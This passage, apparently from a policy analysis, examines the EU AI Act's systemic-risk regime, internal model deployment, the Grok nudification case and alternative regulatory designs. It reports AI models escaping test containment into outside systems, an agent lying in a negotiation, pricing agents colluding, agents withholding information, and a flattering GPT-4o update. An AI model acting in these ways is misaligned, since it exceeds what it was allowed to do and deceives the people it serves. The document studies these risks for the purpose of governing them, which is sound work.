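Agents are even harder to fit into these categories. A hotel manager's agent might sort applications for a cleaning job, which is a high-risk use, and then answer guests, whom it must tell that it is a machine. It might next negotiate a laundry contract, which neither set of rules specifically addresses. Meyers and colleagues point out that the legal regime could shift from task to task. A provider could comply with the high-risk rules throughout, but it would then bear their full cost even for the laundry contract.

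They see a deeper mismatch between the high-risk requirements and AI agents. A duty to be accurate makes sense for a system that reads X-rays, because its output can be checked against a right answer. That duty does little to address an agent that lies to the laundry to get the hotel a lower price. The Act also puts most duties on the provider, although the hotel sets the agent's goals and permissions.

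The model chapter also fits agents poorly, because an agent is a finished system and not a model. Article 55 covers what a model might do with tools, but only for models in the systemic-risk class. The Act's category of "general-purpose AI system" describes many agents well, but Meyers and colleagues call it underdeveloped because few provisions mention it, and those mostly concern supervision and cooperation between firms.

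Under the draft guidelines, Mondaq explains, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as a single system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by giving each agent a harmless part of the work. This does not address harm outside the eight high-risk areas, such as an agent deleting a small company's accounting records, because bookkeeping is not one of those areas.

### Models used only inside the company

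Some models have no outside users, at least for a while. A laboratory's staff may use a new model to write code, check security or help train the next one. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed in 2026 that models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission before they went public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's technical report found that a research model intended only for internal use had played the broadest confirmed role in the company's incident. Whether the AI Act applied to that model is disputed.

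Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, sets out the narrow reading of the Act, in which a provider's duties seem to begin with release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The commentary describes this as a structural gap, because the models that caused the trouble were still in testing. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers also told Euronews that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach.

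Matteo Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds several ways the Act could apply to internal use. The strongest relies on the term "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A laboratory that gives a new system to its engineers in Paris would seem to be putting it into service. A company located in the EU is also a deployer of the systems it uses, and the Act can apply to a system run elsewhere if people use its output in the EU.

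These provisions mention systems, while the duties in Article 55 apply to models. Recital 97 helps connect the two. It treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a laboratory's next product is arguably essential to that product.

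Pistillo accepts that the Act does not cover a model or system that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and that it arguably does not cover testing before the first internal use. He still regards the whole question as open. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they keep it in-house.

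Three situations need separate treatment:

- **A model covered by the Act because of its release.** Its provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks over the model's whole lifecycle, and under the Code this includes development before release. A dangerous test of such a model is therefore relevant to Article 55.
- **An unreleased model that staff already use in their work.** The narrow reading leaves it out, while Pistillo's reading probably includes it.
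- **An unreleased model that the company is only testing.** It is probably outside the Act on both readings, even if it escapes.

OpenAI's research model is hard to classify without knowing what else the staff used it for. Calling it a "research" model is not enough, because a company that studies a model to build better products may not be pursuing science alone. Article 2(8) also excludes tests "in real world conditions" from the testing exemption, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory, so a break-out from a closed test is unlikely to count.

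The wider reading fits the purpose of the rules better. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and laboratories are likely to use that ability internally first. But under Article 2, the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, with no mention of putting a model into service, so a company that challenged the wider reading would have a real chance of winning in court. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, avoids this problem by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

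The AI Office has started questioning OpenAI and Anthropic without waiting to settle whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as raising that question. Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient, Constantin reports. According to the European Commission, the Office then sent formal requests asking about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security.

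Read literally, a question about every breach includes models that the companies never released. The companies can answer it without conceding that the Act applies to those models. If their answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq explains. A company that thinks its unreleased model is exempt would then have a reason to go to court.

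## Risks that arise between models, platforms and institutions

Article 55 requires each provider to assess the risks from its own model. Even a careful provider would struggle to find some harms this way, because they come from the links between models, the platforms that spread their output and the institutions that rely on them.

### What "systemic" means in finance

Hacker and colleagues trace the idea of systemic risk to banking. A widely cited definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott contrasts breakdowns in an entire system with "breakdowns in individual parts or components". Suppose Bank A collapses owing €3 billion to Bank B, which has €2 billion of capital to absorb losses. Bank B fails too and cannot repay Bank C, which may have lent prudently and never dealt with Bank A. Banks that owe each other nothing can also fail together if they all hold the same asset and its price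 falls. In both cases, an inspector examining one bank at a time could miss the danger.

The AI Act's definition partly covers this, since a risk must be able to spread across the value chain. But it attributes the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas research on finance focuses mainly on how the parts of the system interact. Hacker and colleagues think the Act therefore uses "systemic" in a different sense from finance research.

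A legislature can define a word as it likes, so the mismatch in meaning proves little by itself. The Code of Practice also covers interaction between AI systems, since its list of risky tendencies includes colluding with other systems and failing to coordinate with them. But a provider can test its model only against other models it thinks of, and it does not know which models its customers will combine.

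Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

- a single model that very many products or institutions use
- several models that fail in the same way or set off each other's failures
- a model built into a large platform, which spreads what the model produces
- a model built into an institution such as a police force, a bank or a welfare agency

### One model behind many products

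A flaw in a widely used model reaches all its users at about the same time. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

All of a service's users can also lose access at once. The best-documented case involves security software rather than an AI model. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Outages at AI companies, such as one that affected ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services for much of 10 June 2025, have not done damage on that scale. Future outages could do more damage as hospitals and banks build models into their routine work, but this is a forecast.

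The systemic-risk regime best addresses flaws in a single dominant model, because such models are usually large and their providers have to look for dangers. It does less about outages, since none of the four duties in Article 55 is about keeping a model available.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Using several models from different companies protects against a flaw in any one of them only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

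Suppose ten employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all make the same errors, the chance is one in ten. Testing each tool separately would show the same error rate in both cases.

Different language models' errors tend to be partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. But the larger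 and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

That last result gives reason to doubt that competition will produce diversity. It does not mean that better models are worse for society, since they make fewer mistakes. Shared training data are one likely cause of the result. In 2022, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found on standard fairness datasets that systems trained on the same data more consistently failed the same people.

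Models can also affect one another directly. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, put between 24 and 200 AI agents in a group and repeatedly paired them off. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both earned points if their choices matched. The agents saw only their own recent rounds, yet the whole group settled on one name. A small minority that consistently used another name could make the group switch to it. Some groups also strongly favoured a particular name even though the agents showed no preference when tested alone, so testing one agent would not have predicted the group's bias.

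For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agents working in teams, across seven software frameworks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Some were ordinary design faults, but in others one agent ignored what another had told it or withheld information the other needed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models soon set prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

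These experiments are good evidence that a group of agents can behave in ways its members do not. They took place in games, simulated markets and benchmark tasks, so they are weak evidence of large-scale harm. Nobody seems to have documented a disaster outside the laboratory caused by language-model agents reacting to one another. The evidence on shared errors is stronger, but it also measures mistakes on tests more than harm to people.

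### A model inside an institution

Risks at the fourth level have already harmed people, in a case that involved modest technology. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments from many of them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

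The model was only part of the cause. Officials demanded the whole benefit back for small errors, and the courts upheld this for years. This supports Hacker and colleagues' point about institutions, since the same model would have done much less damage in an agency that checked its suspicions properly. A compute threshold could contribute little here, because a model that scores benefit claims needs hardly any compute and is not general-purpose. The Act covers such tools as high-risk systems instead, under rules that apply from December 2027.

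### Grok on X

Hacker and colleagues call the Grok case "a nearly perfect example" of risk that arises from combining a model with a platform. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the parent company of the social network X, and X users can call on it in their public posts. In late December 2025, X released a feature that let Grok edit pictures other people had posted. A user could ask Grok to undress a real woman in a photograph and get the result as a post.

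The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. According to the article, the surge began on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and X did not restrict the image feature until 8 January. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) links to a wider estimate of 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of minors.

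The research group AI Forensics based a smaller study on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81 percent showed people presenting as women and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2 percent figure is rough because the researcher used Google's Gemini model to judge ages.

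A standalone app could have made the same pictures, but X added a supply of photographs, an audience that included people who knew the victims, and a way to publish in one step. Users could also see and copy each other's requests.

The Digital Services Act was the law that fitted best. Under it, X is a very large platform that must assess and reduce systemic risks. X must also assess any new feature before release if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had met these duties for Grok. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) quotes the Commission's list of risks, which includes illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. X could be fined up to 6 percent of its turnover. The Commission also extended an older case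 about X's recommendations because X was moving to a recommender based on Grok.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk assessments X has published mentions Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The duty to assess risks achieves little if a platform can leave out an integrated chatbot.

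*EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that data protection authorities also opened investigations. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom gave X four days in January to explain itself, then began a formal investigation. In October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence but had not yet reached a provisional view. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that by then xAI, renamed SpaceXAI, had stopped British users from making pornographic content with the separate Grok app. Reuters had earlier found that Grok would still sexualise people in pictures even when told they had not consented.

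As of early December 2026, more than ten months after it opened the case, the Commission has not announced a decision either.

The AI Act's model chapter contributed little, even though xAI's leading Grok models are far above the compute threshold and xAI has signed the safety chapter of the Code. In January 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce the duties on model providers. Grok's image generator may also count as a separate model, and xAI could argue that the danger was not specific to high-impact capabilities, since much older image models pose the same danger.

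### The ban on nudifier systems

The Digital Services Act also had a gap because, as Seck and Maier point out, it can address these images only when people share them on an online platform. It does not stop a small website from digitally undressing someone in a picture that the user then sends to classmates.

Members of the European Parliament used the Digital Omnibus, an amendment already under way, to add a ban to the AI Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members behind the ban, thought the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem. He decided that "instead of reprimanding platforms, we should tackle the technology", as quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

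The ban covers systems made for nudification. Whether it covers a general image tool like Grok depends mainly on whether the tool's safeguards are adequate. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A user breaks the ban only by generating the material on purpose. In *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026), Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority says the ban is "not a strict prohibition" because it depends on purpose and use.

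The ban would miss many of the pictures that led to it. For adults, it covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recitals expressly exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions a fake image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. Going by the recitals' wording, the ban does not prohibit a system that makes only pictures like that. The Digital Services Act can go further, because a large platform has to consider gender-based violence even where a particular picture is legal.

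Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, UA.News reports, citing a German think tank. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to supervise the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudifier apps on their services. This is probably the faster way to act against small foreign operators, since they need app stores and search engines to find customers.

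### The Digital Services Act compared with the model rules

The Digital Services Act and the AI Act both use the phrase "systemic risk", but the Digital Services Act starts from how many people a service reaches, while the AI Act starts from how capable a model is.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act's systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission |
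| What counts as a systemic risk | Listed harms: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and security; gender-based violence, health and minors | Risks specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Must the technology be advanced? | No | Yes |
| Must the harm affect the EU market? | No | Yes |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit, data access for approved researchers | Supervision by the AI Office, but no yearly audit in Article 55 |

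Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can pursue harm from fairly ordinary technology. In November 2026, it preliminarily found TikTok in breach because of the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The case did not depend on how TikTok's algorithm compares with the best in the world.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the older law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better. They are right about harm that spreads among users, but the comparison is too favourable to the Digital Services Act in two respects. First, that law has no general definition of systemic risk, and critics they review fear that its open list leaves too much to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. Second, its systemic-risk duties apply only once a service reaches 45 million users. That would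 be far too late for a model that could help with a biological attack, which may be dangerous with a thousand users. The AI Act's focus on capability makes sense for that kind of danger.

### When both laws apply

Recital 118 of the AI Act covers models and systems embedded in a very large platform or search engine. The Digital Services Act already requires the operators of these services to manage risks, so the corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption fails if significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

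Letting a platform's risk assessment cover the AI built into it is meant to spare companies two assessments of the same risk. This works if the platform's assessment does include the AI. Hacker and colleagues want companies to examine how the AI changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the AI's risks, and what new risks come from combining them. For example, an invented quotation attributed to a politician may be a nuisance in a private chat, but it could mislead millions of voters if a search engine puts it above the results on election day.

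None of X's reports mentions Grok, so a presumption that relied on them would have treated duties as fulfilled without any examination of the model. A court should not accept that, and a recital cannot by itself cancel the duties in Article 55. But a company could still cite the recital to argue that it had fulfilled them.

Under the new Article 75 introduced by the 2026 amendment, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office alone supervises the providers of AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine. National Law Review reports that the office can investigate, inspect, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. If Grok on X breaks the nudifier ban, the case now goes to the AI Office rather than a national authority.

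These powers enforce duties that exist elsewhere in the Act and do not create a new duty to look for harm from combining a model with a platform. The amendment's recitals make the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry", though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The officials who oversee platforms may ask the AI Office for its opinion.

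Under those recitals, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a platform's audit reveals that its chatbot repeatedly bypasses a safeguard, the officials who receive the audit may be unable to pass it on as evidence for a case under the AI Act, and the AI Office would have to demand the facts again. The rule protects companies' procedural rights, but it makes it harder to obtain the joint view that Hacker and colleagues recommend.

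### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT, the first chatbot the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, will test this arrangement. The Commission treats it as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers questions partly by searching the web (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. These include assessing risks to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

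It is not entirely clear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. The announcement names the whole service, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the duties as applying to its search function, and notes that only some ChatGPT users use search. The difference matters for a lonely teenager who talks to ChatGPT every night without using search. OpenAI has to consider how those conversations affect minors if the designation covers the whole service, but can leave them out if it covers only search, much as X left out Grok.

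The Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users, so they don't cover smaller chatbots and companion apps. ChatGPT's duties under the AI Act continue alongside any it has under the Digital Services Act. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) warns that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other.

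### Whether other laws are the better place

Defenders of the Act can accept nearly everything above and still deny that the model chapter should change. A language model's provider does not run the tax office that misuses a risk score, and cannot know that ten employers have bought tools with the same blind spot. The tax office, the employers and their supervisors are the ones who can act on such risks.

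Finance offers some support for this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets EU financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that many banks depend on. In November 2025, they named 19 such suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. If banks came to depend on one AI company in the same way, supervisors could add it to the list regardless of how much compute it had used. Competition authorities also know more about prices than the AI Office does, but cartel rules are hard to apply to agents that raise prices without any agreement between their owners.

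The Grok case also partly supports the regime's defenders. An existing law required X to assess the feature before launching it. Vergnolle therefore asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. A broader Article 55 would have required another assessment, which xAI could have neglected too. But slow enforcement is also a reason for a ban like the one Lagodinsky proposed. To apply it, an authority has to show what a system produces and that its safeguards are inadequate, which should be easier than proving that a company misjudged a systemic risk.

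Oversight is weakest for errors that many models share. Banking, employment and competition authorities each oversee their own field, but the same few models are used in all of them. When EU legislators faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis, they created the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole and can issue warnings but not orders. AI has no equivalent body. The closest is the AI Office's scientific panel, but each of its qualified alerts must concern a general-purpose model, which makes them poorly suited to reporting an error that many models share.

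## What critics would put in place of the present rules

Critics of the compute threshold disagree about what should replace it. Some would test what models can do, while others would redefine systemic risk, regulate large AI companies as a whole, or require every firm from developer to deployer to share information about harm. Each proposal would catch some risks that the present rules miss, but two of them conflict with each other.

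### Testing what a model can do

The smallest change would be to keep training compute as a first filter and use capability tests to decide which models belong to the systemic-risk class. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe how such tests could work in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, which they wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre. Their proposal is not the Commission's position.

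They suggest a set of six public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge, GPQA-diamond consists of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, and the hardest level of MATH tests mathematical reasoning. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. Parts of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench test how well a model works as an agent on software and machine-learning problems.

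In a trial, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four on 33 models and combined the results:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each result is the share of correct answers, from 0 to 1. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. That sum accounted for 69 percent of the variation between them. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model that the regulator chooses. For the trial, the researchers arbitrarily chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99.

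The tests and the compute threshold gave opposite answers for some well-known models:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Test score | Above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |

Providers would run the tests in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, such as GPT-4o mini at 63 percent, would need no further tests. Models that passed this stage would take GPQA-diamond and MATH, and only those that did well on both would take the rest. The percentages are illustrative.

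Models that the tests placed in the systemic-risk class would carry the existing duties of Article 55. The level of the compute filter would determine which models the tests could add. With a filter at 10^25 FLOP, the tests could remove Llama 3.1 405B from the class, but DeepSeek-V3 would never be tested. A filter at 10^23, the Commission's indicative figure for general-purpose models, would make DeepSeek-V3 subject to testing, and the inexpensive first test would then determine how most models were classified.

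The best argument for this design is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by what models can do, which tests measure more directly than compute does. Its main weakness is the choice of reference model. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. An early version of o1 scored 2.79 in their trial, and only o3-mini did better. With that version as the reference, DeepSeek-V3 would have dropped out of the class again. They recommend updating the reference every six months and accept that models would leave the class as others improve.

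### Separating the risk from the choice of who bears duties

Hacker and colleagues object to that result because a model that leaves the class is as dangerous as before. They would remove the references to the most advanced models and to the Union market from the definition of systemic risk but keep its other conditions.

Some critics propose four criteria for judging whether a risk is systemic: the scale of the damage, whether it harms society beyond the sum of the individual harms, whether it is reversible, and whether connections between systems let it spread unpredictably. For example, ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. The error was serious for him, but these critics would not call it systemic if such errors are exceptional. They would call the risk systemic if AI produced so many plausible falsehoods that they eroded trust in public information or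 in evidence used in court.

Legislators would then decide separately which providers have to act. Hacker and colleagues mention training compute, a minimum benchmark score, a release date and company size as possible thresholds. For example, a law could treat mass hallucination as a systemic risk in any model but require only companies above a certain size to assess it.

Even if the 10^25 threshold stayed, the new definition would stop the largest providers from leaving hallucination out of their assessments on the ground that older models hallucinate more. But the definition alone would not bring any more providers under the regime. If legislators chose compute again for the second step, DeepSeek-V3 would stay outside it.

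A broader definition also leaves more room for dispute. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can legitimately reach incompatible conclusions about the same systemic risk, and regulators have no principled way to make them agree. The present code names four risks, and naming more would reduce this problem but not remove it.

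### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI. Their sample rule applies to any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. They leave open what these companies would have to do. The lightest option is publishing information about their riskiest activities, and the strictest is inspections like those at nuclear power plants. An intermediate option is appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

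Critics argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might protect a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It might also have a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the company could create a serious risk by connecting them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory usually stays as safe as it was. US law therefore often regulates banks as institutions but medicines one by one.

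Regulating companies rather than models would also avoid some questions about which models the law covers. Suppose a developer uses a model above a compute threshold to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. A model-based law has to specify whether it covers the new model. Under a company-based rule, the developer would report regularly on dangerous capabilities in anything it trains, stores or uses. The rule could expressly include unreleased models, whose status under the EU Act is disputed.

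The obvious objection is that a company could split its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few companies. They take more seriously the objection that smaller companies may also come to have highly dangerous models, and admit that they have no very good answer to it.

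### The American versions

Two US states use company size as a criterion, but only together with a model threshold. DLA Piper (2025) explains that California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers have extra duties if they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires written governance frameworks and incident reports, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

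New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first signed, it defined a large developer by total compute costs above $100 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. It also covered models distilled from larger ones at a compute cost above $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

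| Rule | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None |
| California's SB 53, extra duties | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, extra duties | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | None | AI development spending above $1 billion a year |

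Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of what a company does with AI. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training and earned $50 million would fall under the sample rule but avoid the extra duties in both states. The state laws also identify frontier models by training compute, so they share the weakness of other compute thresholds. According to Jared Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26 FLOP. Such models are not "frontier models" under either law, even if their developer is covered because it once trained a larger one.

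Neither law covers the rest of the value chain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models do not count as frontier developers under New York's law.

### Duties for everyone in the chain

Meyers and colleagues start from the firms that the American laws leave out. They propose a principle of "value-chain neutrality", under which a law should not favour one way of dividing work between firms without a good reason. They would still make one firm mainly responsible before release, so that several firms do not repeat the same checks. After release, every firm in the chain would have to make sure that it and the others had the information needed to comply with the law and deal with incidents.

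In the earlier example of 200 apps built on a model that sometimes encourages self-harm, an app firm that found a case would tell the laboratory, and the laboratory would warn the other 199 firms. Platforms that distribute models could help, but the Act barely addresses such platforms. Microsoft's catalogue, for example, offers business customers more than 1,700 models.

Meyers and colleagues also want the industry to build a shared database of AI incidents. Their examples are the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives each known software flaw a standard identifier, and the US aviation authority's system for sharing safety data. The database would need rules to protect trade secrets and to stop competitors from using it to collude. It would also need to delay some disclosures so that attackers can't exploit flaws before they are fixed.

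The design's great advantage is that it would apply to models of any size or purpose, without relying on legislators to predict which uses will cause harm. But it mostly starts working after something has gone wrong, which makes it a poor defence against a biological attack, where the first incident may be catastrophic. The delay is acceptable for a flaw that causes a hundred small incidents a month, because the first reports can prevent later ones.

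### Five cases under five sets of rules

The table shows how the systemic-risk rules and the four alternatives would treat the main cases that critics raise. "Yes" means somebody would have to look for the large-scale danger before release. "Later" means firms would only have to report and share information after a problem appeared. The capability-test column assumes a compute filter at 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4o as the reference model.

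| Case | Present systemic-risk rules | Capability tests | Separated definition | Company rules | Value-chain duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model below 10^25 FLOP | Only if designated | Yes | Depends on the threshold | Only if the company is large | Later |
| Biological design tool | No, unless it counts as general-purpose | No | No | Usually no | Later, but doubtful |
| Modest chatbot with tens of millions of users | Doubtful | No | Depends on the threshold | Only if the company is large | Later |
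| Image model joined to a platform | Doubtful | No | Probably | Doubtful | Later |
| Many interacting agents | Partly | No | Partly | Only if one company runs them | Later |

The separated definition would cover **the capable model** if legislators chose a benchmark score as the threshold, but not if they chose compute. Under company rules, coverage would depend on the model's owner, so a small reasoning model from OpenAI would be covered, while an equally capable one from a laboratory with a modest budget would not.

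Most of the proposals would not cover a biological tool such as the protein model ESM3. It cannot answer questions in English, so it cannot take the proposed tests. Hacker and colleagues would change the definition of systemic risk but keep it limited to general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule counts only spending on AI meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. That seems to exclude a firm that works only on proteins, though the rule would cover a large AI company that also made a protein tool. Information-sharing duties would apply most easily to a tool that someone had built into a product, and it is less clear that they would apply to a model that researchers download.

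The present rules may not cover **the popular chatbot**, because a designation based mainly on reach is open to legal challenge. Under the separated definition, the chatbot's biases could count as systemic, but the provider would have to assess them only if the threshold included user numbers, which Hacker and colleagues do not list among their examples. Meyers and colleagues favour user numbers over compute as a simple measure, because user numbers are technologically neutral and harder to manipulate. Combining the two proposals would cover the chatbot before release.

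**The image model** resembles Grok on X. It is doubtful that the present systemic-risk rules cover the danger it poses, since much older image models pose the same one. The proposed tests do not measure images. The separated definition fits better, since nudification is one of the examples given for it, but the provider would still have to be above whatever threshold legislators chose. A company rule would probably cover a developer as large as xAI, but it might not cover this harm, because Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with new dangers from the most advanced AI and point out that distributing child sexual abuse material is already illegal. Information sharing would add little, because xAI and X belong to the same group.

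For **interacting agents**, the present rules require a provider in the systemic-risk class to assess only its own model, and capability tests also cover one model at a time. The separated definition would cover the danger, since unpredictable spread is among its criteria, but each provider would still assess only its own model. Ball and Ramakrishnan address the case of a single developer running hundreds of small models in parallel, but not that of ten firms whose pricing agents learn to keep prices high.

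Value-chain duties might help with those ten firms if the firms pooled their records. The Act already has a limited precedent for this. Meyers and colleagues note that monitoring of high-risk systems after release includes their interaction with other AI systems. But each firm would first have to recognise high prices as an incident, and a firm that profits from them has little reason to report them.

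### What the designs would cost

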